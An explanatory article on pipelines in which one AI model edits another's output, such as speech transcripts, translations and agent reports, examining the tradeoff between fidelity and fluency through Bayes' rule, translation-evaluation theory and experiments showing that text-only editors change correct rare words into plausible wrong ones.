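# When one AI model edits another's output: fidelity and fluency in corrected transcripts, translations and agent reports

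## Models that edit other models' output

Many AI systems produce text in stages. A first system transcribes a recording, translates a document, or searches files and reports what it found. A second model, called the editor model or editor, then revises that text. The editor is usually a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The source evidence is the material the first system worked from: the audio for a transcript, the original text for a translation, and the log of actions and results for a report by an agent, which is a language model that acts through software tools.

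An editing model can correct real mistakes, but it can also replace an unlikely wording that the source supports with a more likely one. Someone who reads only the finished text cannot tell which has happened. Much depends on what the editor receives, which varies by type of pipeline.

### From audio to an edited transcript

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software, also called a recogniser, turns recorded speech into text. It uses the audio to identify the speech sounds, and what it learned about language in training to predict the most likely words for those sounds (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026, *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*).

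In the simplest pipeline, a language model receives the recogniser's transcript with an instruction to correct it. OpenAI's *Speech to text*, a guide for software developers, includes a program that does this, mainly for those who still use the company's older Whisper recogniser. The program sends the audio to the recogniser, then sends the transcript to a text model with a list of product names and an instruction to fix spelling discrepancies using only the context provided, which is the transcript and the list. The text model never receives the audio, and OpenAI tells developers to check corrections against the recording.

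Other pipelines give the editor several transcripts at once. Recognisers can produce these by beam search, which the textbook chapter *Machine Translation* describes for translation systems. At each step, the program extends every partial version it has kept with every possible next piece, scores the results by probability, and keeps only the best few. The most likely versions at the end form an N-best list.

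Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, used lists of five candidate transcripts in West Frisian, a language with about 400,000 speakers in the north of the Netherlands. One test sentence was *der wiene mar sa'n tweintich minsken op de ynformaasjejûn*, "there were only about twenty people at the information evening". All five candidates began with *de* instead of *der* and had *mat*, *moat* or *hat* instead of *mar* ("only"). They also all split the last word in two, as *ynformaasje jûn*, so choosing any of them would have left errors. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, instructed to write a corrected sentence, produced the correct one exactly, including the three words that no candidate contained.

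*Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement* (Peyghan, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "rescoring", which re-ranks existing candidates, from "correction", which writes a new transcript. Correction can produce words outside the list, which is how *mar* was recovered, but it can also produce words the speaker never said. An N-best list carries a little information about the audio, because candidates often differ where the sound was unclear. *LightBeam* (2026) concerns speech neuroprostheses, devices that decode attempted speech from brain activity. Its editor receives ten candidate sentences and an instruction to return the most "accurate, coherent, and grammatical" transcription. The editor can judge coherence and grammar from the candidates, but it has little evidence of accuracy beyond the points where they agree.

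Some designs give the editor the recording as well as the transcript. Supplying the source evidence along with the text to be corrected is called grounding. With recordings, it requires a model that accepts audio, and most text-editing models do not.

### From a foreign text to an edited translation

Post-editing means correcting a machine translation instead of translating from scratch. People do it for a living, and the international standard ISO 18587 (ISO, 2017) sets requirements for full human post-editing and for post-editors' competence. Post-editing by another system is usually called automatic post-editing.

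*North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes an automatic pipeline from the AI company Cohere in which one model translates the source text, marks where its draft contains errors, and then rewrites the draft using those marks. In training, the model post-edited drafts both with and without error marks. Kocmi and colleagues call post-editing without marks "blind", which is a little misleading because the model receives the source text either way.

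Unlike many transcript editors, translation editors commonly have the original to check against. The difference narrows when the original is speech. For the speech portion of one test, Kocmi and colleagues gave their translation models an automatic transcript. A post-editor in that position can compare the translation with the transcript but cannot discover speech recognition errors.

### From agents to a final report

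In many agent systems, one model, the orchestrator, divides a task among other agents and writes the answer from their results. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* describes a system in which a lead agent plans a search strategy and starts several subagents to search in parallel.

According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a subagent's tool calls and their results stay with the subagent, and only its final message returns to the parent agent. A subagent may read dozens of files and send the parent a concise summary. The parent may then summarise that message in its own answer, unless the developer has instructed it to keep the wording. The user can therefore receive a summary of a summary, written by a model that may not have opened any of the files. Transcripts of the subagent's work persist in separate files, but the parent does not ordinarily work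 from them.

In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) formally describe the same arrangement. The orchestrator's context starts as the user's query and grows by one worker agent's output at each step. They also score orchestrators on "faithfulness", meaning how accurately they understand and use those outputs, without invention. This measures faithfulness to the workers' reports, so an orchestrator can score perfectly and still be wrong about a file that a worker misreported.

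| Pipeline | Source evidence | What the first system returns | What the editor usually receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | The audio | One transcript or an N-best list | The text alone; the audio too in grounded designs |
| Translation | The foreign text | A draft translation | The foreign text and the draft, sometimes with errors marked |
| Agents | Files, tool calls and their results | A final message | The user's request and the agents' final messages |

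### Scoring, flagging, proposing and replacing

Whoever builds a pipeline also decides what the second model may do to the text. The model may give the text a numerical score or flag doubtful passages without changing them. It may also propose edits alongside the original for a person or another program to accept or reject, or it may replace the text itself.

Translation research gives some of these powers to separate systems. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes one system for predicting quality scores and another for detecting error spans, each built for a different subtask of an evaluation contest. For each suspected error, the detector returns the text, its severity and category, and the surrounding words, which distinguish it from the same phrase elsewhere in the sentence.

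Only replacement removes the original from view, and a bad replacement looks like the rest of the text. A bad score or misplaced flag leaves the words unchanged, and a bad proposal does harm only if someone accepts it. The Python version of OpenAI's sample program sends the raw transcript straight to the editing model and returns only the edited text. A developer who copies it can't compare the two versions without adding a line to save the original.

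Developers can limit a model's power to edit by limiting the tools they give it. Anthropic's example is a document reviewer that can read and search files but cannot change them. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, also automatically scans each subagent's final message before the parent model reads it. The scan can add a warning line and disarm certain control tags by inserting a backslash, but it never removes or rewords the subagent's text. The parent model has no such restriction by default.

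### Fidelity and fluency

Fidelity is how closely a text's content matches the source evidence, with nothing added or left out. Fluency is how natural, grammatical and plausible a text is, judged without the source evidence. Both ideas come from translation evaluation. *Machine Translation* gives "adequacy" as the usual term for the first, with "faithfulness" and "fidelity" as alternatives.

Anyone who knows the language can judge fluency from the text alone, but judging fidelity requires the original evidence or a trustworthy substitute, such as a careful human translation. According to *Machine Translation*, raters without translation expertise find the two difficult to separate, so their training includes examples that show the difference. When Kocmi and colleagues had a language model score fluency and fidelity separately and then averaged the scores, its agreement with human raters in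 pairwise comparisons rose slightly, from 50.6% to 51.0%.

An edit can serve fluency at the expense of fidelity. *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* (Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment on a medical dictation in which the speaker said "loss of hair" and the first transcript was correct. A model editing the transcript without the audio changed the phrase to "loss of hearing". A reader would find the new phrase at least as natural, since it is good English and typical of what doctors dictate, but it names a different complaint. The same model left the original phrase alone when it had the recording.

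### Word error rate

The standard measure of a transcript's accuracy is word error rate (WER). A program aligns the transcript with a reference transcript made by a person, and counts the words that differ:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words in the reference

Harrington and colleagues illustrate word error rate (WER) with the four-word sentence "I was at home". "He was at home" contains one substitution, "I was home" one deletion, and "I was not at home" one insertion, so each transcript has a WER of 25%. Because WER gives every word the same weight, the added "not", which would reverse an alibi, counts the same as the missing "at", which makes no material difference. A conventional count also records three errors for a recogniser's single mishearing of "summer's" as "some of us".

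Good recognisers now have low error rates. The Decoder's *GPT Transcribe improves on its predecessor* reports a rate of 3.31%, or about one word in thirty, for a commercial model that OpenAI released in 2026. Error rates depend heavily on conditions, though. Harrington and colleagues put the best system on a public leaderboard at around 2% on read speech and 5–12% on spontaneous speech. In their own quiet-room recordings of young men with regional British accents, errors made up around 10% of the transcript.

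### Which changes are unfaithful

Some wrong words in an edited transcript come from the speech recogniser rather than the editor, and these errors can also be fluent. In the recordings that Harrington and colleagues studied, the recogniser transcribed "music or radio" as "music already". The researchers themselves could not reliably make out 69 stretches of speech. The recogniser supplied words for 57 of these and skipped the other 12 without marking a gap. An editor that receives such a transcript is therefore working with guesses that look the same as the words around them.

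A legitimate correction, or repair, turns wrong content into right content. Whisper transcribed a dictated "seizure" as "see you soon", and the editor that Kudryavtsev and colleagues tested restored "seizure" when it had the audio. Damage is the reverse, as with the patient's hair. An editor can also swap one wrong word for another. The recogniser transcribed the antifungal drug oxiconazole as "oxyconosol", which is not a word, and the editor without audio changed this to "oxycontin", a brand of opioid painkiller. The swap leaves WER unchanged but makes the transcript worse, because "oxyconosol" might have made a reader stop and check.

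An editor may also change only the style, writing "going to" for "gonna", "they were" for "they was", or "postoperative" for "post operative". The meaning stays the same, but a word-by-word comparison treats these differences like any others, so the word error rate can rise or fall with spelling conventions alone. Whether a change of style is harmless depends on what the text is for. Tidied grammar is fine in the minutes of a meeting, but in a verbatim record, which is meant to keep the speaker's own words, it is a small departure from the evidence.

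How an editor arrived at a word does not determine whether the word is faithful. Using general knowledge and no audio, the same model correctly changed "forxa" to "forxiga", a diabetes drug. Readers would need the recording to tell that edit apart from the one that produced "oxycontin".

### Why pipelines have editors at all

The model that produced the output is often hard to improve directly. Peyghan and colleagues point out that redesigning a speech recogniser is costly, and that further training an existing one requires recordings with matching transcripts, which are scarce for many languages. Many recognisers are also closed cloud services that customers cannot modify. An editing model needs only the recogniser's output. It can also take in more background information. Whisper accepts a prompt of at most 224 tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI recommends using a text model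 for longer lists of terms. In agent systems, the attraction is that an orchestrator that receives only final messages does not fill its limited working context with everything its subagents read.

Editing can also raise average quality, sometimes by a lot. Kocmi and colleagues raised the score of Cohere's translation model from 83.6 to 84.4 out of 100 on a 2026 test by adding marking and post-editing steps. The gains were far larger for Frisian transcripts, where Hao and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as the editor and cut the word error rate (WER) from 13.5% to 8.9% on a public collection of recordings. On a second set, WER fell from 21.1% to 13.8%. The model is unlikely to have memorised that set, because its sentences came from an offline storybook and from a native speaker who wrote them for the study. Always choosing the best of the five candidate transcripts for each sentence would have lowered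 WER only to 18.0%. The editor improved 54.9% of the sentences in the second set and made 7.5% worse.

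## Why an editor falls back on its expectations

An editor that restores a missing Frisian word and one that turns "loss of hair" into "loss of hearing" both combine the text they received with a prior, which is what a model or person expects before considering the evidence. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, gives the weight that the text and the prior should each have. It also shows how an editor can damage a correct transcript even when it makes the best guess available.

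### Weighing evidence against the prior

The first statistical speech recognisers treated speech as a message that had passed through a noisy channel. The speaker chose words, W, the channel turned them into audio, X, and the recogniser worked back from the audio to the words. McDermott, Sak and Variani (2020), in *A Density Ratio Approach to Language Model Fusion*, write the rule for this as:

P(W | X) = p(X | W) × P(W) ÷ p(X)

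P(W | X) is the probability that the speaker said W, given the audio. On the right, p(X | W) measures how well the audio fits those words, and P(W) is the prior, their probability before hearing the audio. The last term, p(X), is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which is most probable. For two candidates, the odds after hearing the audio are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the first candidate's p(X | W) to the second's.

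In an invented example, a speaker says either a rare phrase or a common one that sounds much like it. In recordings of this kind, speakers choose the rare phrase 1% of the time and the common one 99%, so the prior odds are 1 to 99. This speaker said the rare phrase, and the audio fits it 200 times better than the common one. The odds become 200 to 99 in favour of the rare phrase, a probability of about 0.67, so a recogniser that follows Bayes' rule writes the rare phrase.

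An editor without the audio has only the transcript, which is weaker evidence. Suppose this recogniser writes the rare phrase 80% of the time when someone says it, and 4% of the time when someone says the common phrase. Seeing the rare phrase in a transcript is then evidence of 80 to 4, or 20 to 1, that the speaker said it. With prior odds of 1 to 99, the probability that the speaker said it is still only about 0.17. The editor's best guess is therefore the common phrase, and acting on that guess introduces an error whenever the recogniser had correctly written the rare one.

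On average, though, the change makes the transcripts more accurate. Among 10,000 such recordings, speakers say the rare phrase in 100 and the common one in 9,900. The recogniser writes the rare phrase correctly 80 times and wrongly 396 times. An editor that replaces it every time repairs 396 transcripts and damages 80, and the number of wrong transcripts falls from 416 to 100. But the rare phrase no longer appears in any transcript, and all 100 remaining errors are in recordings where the speaker said it.

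The result depends heavily on the prior. In a specialist clinic where speakers used the rare phrase 20% of the time, the same 20-to-1 evidence from the transcript would raise the phrase's probability to about 0.83, and the editor would leave it alone. This is why a list of likely terms, like the one in OpenAI's sample program, can help an editor that has no audio. Human listeners also use context to interpret unclear speech, and it can mislead them.

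### Using the prior twice

End-to-end recognisers learn to go straight from audio to words. They have no separate language model, but they still have a prior. *Minimum Word Error Rate Training with Language Model Fusion* (2021) describes how such a recogniser implicitly learns an "internal" language model from the transcripts in its training data. The recogniser's output therefore already reflects expectations about wording as well as the audio.

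An editor can count the prior twice if it treats that output as though it came from the sound alone. In the invented example, the recogniser combined the audio with the prior and got odds of about 2 to 1 for the rare phrase. If an editor takes those odds as the strength of the acoustic evidence and applies the same prior again, it gets odds of about 1 to 49.

| Evidence | Calculation of the odds | Probability of the rare phrase |
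|---|---|---|
| Audio, prior used once | 200 × 1/99 | 0.67 |
| Transcript only, prior used once | 20 × 1/99 | 0.17 |
| Audio, prior used twice | 200 × 1/99 × 1/99 | 0.02 |

For the rare phrase to be chosen, the audio must favour it by more than 99 to 1 if the prior is used once, and by more than 9,801 to 1 if the prior is used twice.

The last row is an extreme case. It assumes only two candidates, that the recogniser and the editor have the same prior, that each applies it at full strength, and that the editor treats the recogniser's conclusion as raw evidence. An editor that used the recogniser's response rates, such as the 80% and 4% above, would avoid this mistake, because those rates already include the effect of the recogniser's prior. If the editor's prior suits the material better than the recogniser's, using both can even improve the result.

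Speech engineers met this problem when they began adding outside language models to end-to-end recognisers. The usual method, shallow fusion, adds the two models' log-probabilities. Apart from a term for length, each candidate's score is:

score = log P(W | X) + λ log P(W)

Here λ is the weight of the added model. A full calculation would also subtract the recogniser's own prior, but *Residual Language Model for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2022) notes that in practice developers leave that term out because it is intractable.

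McDermott and colleagues estimated the missing term. They trained one language model on the recogniser's own training transcripts and another on text from the new setting, then multiplied the recogniser's probability by the ratio of the second model's probability to the first's. Their recogniser had learned from about 190,000 hours of YouTube audio, and they tested it on spoken search queries. Its word error rate was 17.5% on its own and 14.5% after shallow fusion with a model of search queries. Also dividing out the old prior lowered it to 12.5%.

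A second prior helped even without the correction, because the added model suited search queries much better than one trained on YouTube transcripts. But its weight, λ, had to stay low. In one set of development tests of shallow fusion, raising λ from 0.3 to 0.45 increased the word error rate from 14.83% to 16.25%.

One weakness of the correction is that it assumes speech sounds much the same in both settings. Another, which *Acoustic Model Fusion for End-to-end Speech Recognition* (2023) points out, is that it relies heavily on the idea that an end-to-end recogniser can be split into an acoustic part and a language part. A rival method, described in *Internal Language Model Estimation for Domain-Adaptive End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2020), blanks out the audio input and measures what the recogniser still predicts. The 2023 paper warns that this estimate may be too simple to be precise.

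Someone who sends a finished transcript to a language model usually can't make either correction, because the transcript arrives without its probabilities. They also have no λ to turn down. The nearest equivalent is an instruction such as "If unsure, leave the fragment unchanged", which Kudryavtsev and colleagues gave to one of their text-only editors.

### Probable answers to fixed questions

Large language models do not explicitly do this arithmetic, so experiments are needed to show whether they rely on their priors in the same way. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that they would. It argued that because the models learn by predicting the next word of internet text, they should be sensitive to how probable an answer is, even when the input completely determines the correct one.

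*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded a message in a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% of the time when it was an improbable sequence of words. Editing a mostly correct transcript is similar, because the editor should copy most of it exactly, however odd the wording. GPT-4 dates from 2023, though, and the gap may be much smaller in newer models.

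### The accuracy–naturalness tradeoff

In the invented example, the editing rule that made the fewest errors removed the rare phrase altogether. The same effect occurs in image restoration. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) consider a signal that can be −1, 0 or 1, with random noise added. Under their formula, if 0 occurs 20% of the time and the other values 40% each, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the rule with the fewest errors never outputs 0. They also added noise to a set of pictures, of which about one in eleven were blank and the rest were handwritten digits. As the noise increased, the most probable restoration was more often a blank.

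They then proved a general result about distortion and perceptual quality. Distortion is the average difference between a restored image and the original. Perceptual quality depends on how far the restored images, taken together, differ statistically from real ones, whether or not each resembles its own original. When the damage to an image leaves real doubt about the original, there is a limit to how good a method can be on both measures, and at that limit it can improve one only by worsening the other. This holds however distortion is measured.

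The price isn't constant. For squared error and one common measure of statistical distance, *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives a formula for the limit, which researchers derived in 2021:

D(P) = D* + (P* − P)²

D* is the lowest possible distortion, P* is how far the images restored with that distortion are from looking real as a group, and P is the distance a designer accepts, anywhere from P* down to zero. Closing the first tenth of the gap between P* and zero adds only 1% of the distortion that closing all of it would add, and closing half adds 25%. *Looks Too Good To Be True* (2024) proves a related result, that high perceptual quality in restored images brings more hallucination, meaning uncertainty about what the original showed.

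Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, extended the theory to translation, where input and output are in different languages and there is no original to reconstruct. They treat a translation system, Q, as a rule that gives each possible translation y of a source text x some probability. Its accuracy is the negative of the average error Δ, where Δ compares a translation with the source, a human reference translation or both. Its naturalness is −D(Q_y, R_y). Here Q_y is the overall distribution of the system's output, R_y is the distribution of ordinary text in the target language, and D is a statistical distance between them. The best accuracy available at naturalness N or better is then:

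A(N) = the maximum of −Δ(Q) over all systems Q for which −D(Q_y, R_y) ≥ N

Their theorem shows that A(N) never rises as N rises. It also shows that if D is convex in its first argument, as many common distances are, A(N) is concave, so each equal gain in naturalness lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

The first part holds because every system that meets a strict naturalness requirement also meets a looser one. Tightening the requirement can only remove systems, and the best of those that remain can't be more accurate than the best of the original group. The proof of the second part combines the most accurate systems at two levels of naturalness by tossing a weighted coin to decide which one translates each text. The mixture's accuracy is the weighted average of theirs, and its naturalness is at least the weighted average of the two levels. The best system at that average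 level must therefore be at least as accurate as the mixture, as concavity requires.

The theorem does not by itself establish a tradeoff, however, because a curve that never rises could still be flat. Flamich and colleagues argue for the tradeoff separately. Their standard of natural English should not depend on a text's original language, but the most accurate system's output does, so the two would match only by an unlikely coincidence. This is persuasive, but it is an argument about how to define naturalness. They also prove a version that takes human translations as the standard. If a source text leaves any doubt about its translation, no measure of accuracy can guarantee that the most accurate system is perfectly natural both for the texts in question and for every slightly different mix of texts.

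The paper's example is the German sentence *Meine Lehrerin ist nett*. The natural translation, "My teacher is nice", drops the information that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd.

The theorem also covers pipelines, because a translator and its editor form one translation system, and editing cannot take their final output past the limit. But it concerns naturalness across a system's whole output, not the fluency of one sentence. A single translation can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly fluent. An editor that always prefers the more common phrase may make each sentence more fluent while making its output as a whole less natural, because rare phrases disappear.

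### What the 2024 translation contest showed

Flamich and colleagues tested the idea on entries to the 2024 round of WMT, an annual machine translation contest. To estimate the curve, they had Gemini 1.5 Flash write 1,024 German translations of each English test sentence. They scored each candidate's accuracy with chrF, which counts character overlap with a reference translation, or Comet, a neural network trained to predict human ratings. They measured naturalness by the probability that Gemma 2, a small language model, assigned to the text. They then chose the best candidate for each sentence under many weightings of the two scores.

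The resulting curves sloped downward and were concave, as the theory predicts. But selecting candidates this way would produce such a curve from almost any varied pool, so the curves are better evidence of how steep the tradeoff is than of whether it exists. The method also overestimates what is achievable. All the contest entries lay below the curves, and the ones that human judges preferred were generally closer to them.

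The human ratings are more informative. WMT's annotators mark individual errors and classify them by type and severity, using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). Flamich and colleagues separated errors of meaning from errors of style and grammar, and plotted the systems by their scores on each. Among the weaker systems, better accuracy went with better fluency. Among the strongest, better accuracy went with worse fluency, most clearly in English–German and Japanese–Chinese. An entry from the company Unbabel, apparently tuned to score well on Comet, led the automatic rankings and had strong accuracy, but its fluency suffered and human judges preferred other systems. Each language pair had only a handful of systems near the top, so the plots suggest a tradeoff but don't measure it precisely.

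### Many sentences and one sentence

Translation researchers had long believed almost the opposite, that accuracy and fluency rise together so closely that raters can hardly tell them apart. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, found that both views can be right. In Simpson's paradox, a relationship in pooled data vanishes or reverses within each group. Here each group is the set of translations of a single sentence, so accuracy and fluency can rise together across the pooled data even if one falls as the other rises within each set.

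The first three rows below show Lim and colleagues' ratings, out of 25, for German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book." The other three show invented ratings for a hypothetical harder sentence.

| Source sentence | Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | *gab* ("gave") | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Refund | *habe … ausgestellt* ("issued") | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| Refund | *stellte … aus* ("issued", formal) | 25.0 | 23.0 |
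| Harder (invented) | First | 15.0 | 17.0 |
| Harder (invented) | Second | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Harder (invented) | Third | 17.0 | 15.0 |

The correlation between accuracy and fluency is −0.85 among translations of the refund sentence and −1 among translations of the invented one. Across all six translations it is +0.92, because translations of the easier sentence score higher on both measures, and this difference outweighs the differences among translations of the same sentence.

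Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect the pattern within sentences. For a given source x, the probability of a translation y is proportional to p(x | y) × p(y). The first factor measures accuracy, because it is high if someone could recover the source from the translation. The second is high if the translation is ordinary language. For all of a translator's good options, the product is close to its maximum. Since it hardly varies among them, one factor can be higher only where the other is lower.

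In three collections of human and machine translations, Lim and colleagues estimated both factors with a translation model. Among translations of the same sentence, the two were usually negatively correlated, but across each whole collection the correlation was between +0.63 and +0.69. Human ratings, available for two of the collections, were also mostly negatively correlated within sentences. Across the whole collection, they correlated at +0.39 in one and showed almost no relationship in the other.

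Bayes' rule may not explain the human ratings, though. Across sentences, the strength of the tradeoff according to the model had almost no correlation with its strength according to people.

An editor works on one sentence at a time, so the relevant relationship is between fluency and accuracy across versions of the same sentence. A developer may find that fluent outputs are usually accurate only because easy sentences tend to come out both fluent and accurate. That finding doesn't show that making a particular sentence more fluent will make it more accurate.

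The tension between fluency and faithfulness can also be slight. Griebel and Underwood (2026), in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, compared 130,486 paragraphs translated from 106 novels. They measured fluency by how closely a paragraph's grammar resembled that of novels written in English, and faithfulness with an automatic score, COMET-KIWI. After they adjusted for paragraph length, the correlation between the two was −0.08 for human translations, −0.05 for Google Translate and +0.01 for TranslateGemma, a recent language model built for translation. Because they pooled different paragraphs, these figures could hide a stronger tradeoff among translations of the same paragraph. COMET-KIWI may also favour translations that keep close to the structure of the source.

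### Scores that favour one side

Developers often choose or train an editor by an automatic score, and if that score favours accuracy over fluency, or the reverse, the editor is likely to do the same. In *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?*, Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025) used WMT's human ratings to find pairs of translation systems in which one was better on adequacy, their term for accuracy, and the other on fluency. Such pairs made up 26% to 33% of the total, depending on the test set. The researchers then checked which system in these pairs each automatic score ranked higher.

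| Score | What it uses | Sided with adequacy | Sided with fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi 22 XXL | Source and translation | 78% | 22% |
| BLEU | Translation and human reference | 71% | 29% |
| Comet 22 | Source, translation and reference | 67% | 33% |
| MetricX-24 | Source, translation and reference | 64% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 | Translation alone | 38% | 62% |

The standard translation scores favour adequacy over fluency, except for Gemma 3, which measures only the probability a language model assigns to the translation. It doesn't use the source text, which *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) treats as essential for judging adequacy. A text-only editor also lacks the source. Gemma 3 still favoured adequacy 38% of the time, perhaps because clumsy translations are often inaccurate too.

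WMT also ranks the scores themselves by how well they reproduce the human ranking of the competing systems. Shayegh and colleagues found that this test favours adequacy as well. The systems differed more in adequacy than in fluency, so adequacy largely decided the human ranking. The researchers then built artificial systems by regrouping real translations so that the two qualities varied more equally. On one measure of agreement with the human ranking, CometKiwi 22 XXL fell from first place to seventh out of thirteen.

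Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, object that such artificial systems are unrealistic and that nobody knows the true mix of systems a fair test should reflect. They instead weight the real systems differently so that the user can choose the balance between adequacy and fluency. As the balance shifted, the ranking of leading scores changed on Chinese–English data from 2023 but stayed largely stable on English–German data from 2024. How much the bias matters therefore depends on the dataset.

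### Weak drafts and strong drafts

These results still allow an edit to improve both fidelity and fluency. The theorem limits the best possible systems, and most drafts come from systems well short of that. Blau and Michaeli found that image restoration methods far from the limit could improve in both respects, and the weaker WMT systems followed the same pattern. GPT-5.1's edits to the Frisian transcripts also fit this pattern, because correcting a misspelt or wrongly divided word usually makes the text both more fluent and closer to what the speaker said.

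The best fidelity an editor can achieve also depends on what it receives. Access to the source can raise this limit but cannot lower it, because the editor could always ignore the source and work from the draft alone. Access helps most where the source settles something the draft leaves open. It helps least where the source itself is unclear, because an editor given indistinct audio still has to rely mostly on its prior expectations.

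Editing cannot make an already correct draft more faithful. It may improve the style, but any change to the content makes the draft less faithful, and text-only editors do make such changes in experiments. Whether a pipeline benefits overall from editing every draft therefore depends partly on how many drafts were already correct.

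## Experiments on speech transcripts

Word error rate (WER) shows whether editing made a set of transcripts more accurate, but not how many correct words the editor changed to wrong ones. An editor that corrects 100 words and introduces 90 new errors scores the same as one that corrects ten and introduces none. Kudryavtsev and colleagues therefore counted corrections and new errors separately, and compared editing with and without the audio.

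### Repair, damage and insertions

A transcript gets each word of the reference either right or wrong, and the wrong ones are the substitutions and deletions. An editor can change their number only by repairing some words or damaging others. Insertions, which match no word in the reference, make up the rest of the WER. This gives an exact identity:

fall in WER = (words repaired − words damaged + insertions removed) ÷ words in the reference

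If the editor adds more insertions than it removes, the last term in the brackets is negative.

In an invented example, a doctor dictates the eight words "she has had loss of hair since June". The recogniser writes "she has had the loss of hair since tune", with one insertion and one substitution, so the WER is 25%. An editor returns "she has had loss of hearing since June". It has removed "the" and corrected "tune", but changed "hair" to "hearing". The WER halves to 12.5%, although the transcript now gives the wrong complaint.

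The identity does not capture swaps of one wrong word for another, such as "oxyconosol" for "oxycontin". The counts can also depend on how a program aligns the two texts, though an alternative alignment rule changed none of the study's rates by more than 0.02 percentage points.

Two further measures apply to whole transcripts. The break-rate is the share of error-free inputs that contain at least one error after editing, and the fix-rate is the share of faulty inputs that contain fewer errors after editing. *Ontology Memory-Augmented ASR Correction for Long Text-Speech Interleaved Conversations* (2026) uses similar measures because an overall error rate does not show how a model edits. One of the editing models it tested, Qwen2.5-14B, rewrote far too much.

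### Editing with and without the audio

The main editor in the study was Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that accepts both audio and text. It worked under five conditions:

| Condition | Text supplied | Audio supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Self-correction without audio | Gemini's own draft transcript | No |
| Self-correction with audio | Gemini's own draft transcript | Yes |
| Cross-system correction without audio | A separate recogniser's transcript | No |
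| Cross-system correction with audio | A separate recogniser's transcript | Yes |
| Fresh transcription | None | Yes |

The researchers used three sets of recordings: 3,000 Russian sentences on scientific subjects, read by a speech synthesiser; 300 extracts from Russian audiobooks; and 300 English medical dictations. The separate recogniser was GigaAM for Russian and a version of Whisper for English. After excluding recordings with missing outputs, they compared results on 2,260, 270 and 284 recordings respectively.

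| Recordings | Text edited | WER before | WER after, no audio | WER after, with audio | Break-rate, no audio | Break-rate, with audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Russian | Gemini's draft | 2.39% | 5.17% | 2.25% | 31.9% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | Gemini's draft | 10.04% | 9.66% | 9.21% | 16.3% | 1.0% |
| English medical | Gemini's draft | 17.65% | 16.77% | 16.86% | 12.8% | 2.3% |
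| Synthetic Russian | Recogniser's output | 3.95% | 3.26% | 1.78% | 18.1% | 2.6% |
| Russian audiobooks | Recogniser's output | 7.29% | 6.81% | 5.64% | 4.0% | 3.0% |
| English medical | Recogniser's output | 16.06% | 16.11% | 14.54% | 13.8% | 6.9% |

Gemini introduced errors into 12.8% to 31.9% of its own correct drafts without the audio, but only 1.0% to 2.6% with it. The audio also reduced this rate for the separate recogniser's output, but by less, especially on the audiobooks. The rates for audiobooks and medical dictation are rough because those sets contained few error-free transcripts and spelling-only changes were counted as errors.

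Much of this damage did not show up in the WER. On the synthetic recordings, 65% of the recogniser's transcripts were already correct. Text-only editing introduced errors into 18.1% of those, or about 12% of all the transcripts, yet the WER still fell from 3.95% to 3.26%.

In self-correction, giving the model the audio reduced damage by 0.88 to 2.83 words per 100 reference words. It also reduced repair by 0.15 to 0.74 words per 100, because the model changed less of the text. With the audio, for example, Gemini left "forxa" in its draft instead of correcting it to "forxiga".

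In cross-system correction, giving the correcting model the audio reduced damage and increased repair on all three sets. On medical dictation, repaired words rose from 2.06% to 3.31% of the reference. For example, Gemini changed the recogniser's "oxyconosol" to "oxycontin" without the audio, but to the correct "oxiconazole" with it.

Kudryavtsev and colleagues suggest that processing the audio again gave Gemini little information it hadn't already used in its draft, whereas the audio was new evidence when it corrected another system's transcript. But Gemini may instead have transcribed the recording again without using its draft, which would reproduce most of the same words. The draft may even have limited the improvement. On medical dictation, fresh transcription lowered the word error rate by 2.53 points from the draft's level, while correcting the draft with the audio lowered it by only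 0.79.

More detailed results, available only for the synthetic recordings, suggest that many of the errors introduced were in rare words. Text-only self-correction reduced the share of specialist terms that appeared correctly from 69.0% to 66.1%. It also nearly quadrupled the character error rate, which counts wrong letters instead of wrong words, from 0.67% to 2.57%. Misspellings would have raised that rate less, so the editor was probably replacing whole words.

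Access to the audio helped self-correction about as much on noisy recordings as on the original ones. On 250 of the synthetic recordings, WER after self-correction was 2.84 points lower with the audio than without it. After the researchers added echo and heavy noise, both error rates rose sharply, but the gap was 2.89 points.

### Insertions in medical dictation

The audio prevented much of the damage but did not lower the WER for self-correction on medical dictation. Repair and damage together improved by 0.98 points when the editor had the audio, but insertions cancelled the gain. Insertions in Gemini's drafts amounted to 4.47% of the words in the reference. Editing without the audio cut this to 3.29%, while editing with it cut it only to 4.37%.

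Many of these insertions were spelling differences. Of the 182 inserted words in the drafts, 77 were halves of compounds written as one word in the reference, such as "post operative" and "10 mg". The text-only editor joined many of them, reducing the number to 40, while the editor with audio left 80. The editor with audio also transcribed more hesitations, raising the number of "uh"s from 6 to 14. These counted as errors when scored against the reference, although a verbatim record might need to keep them.

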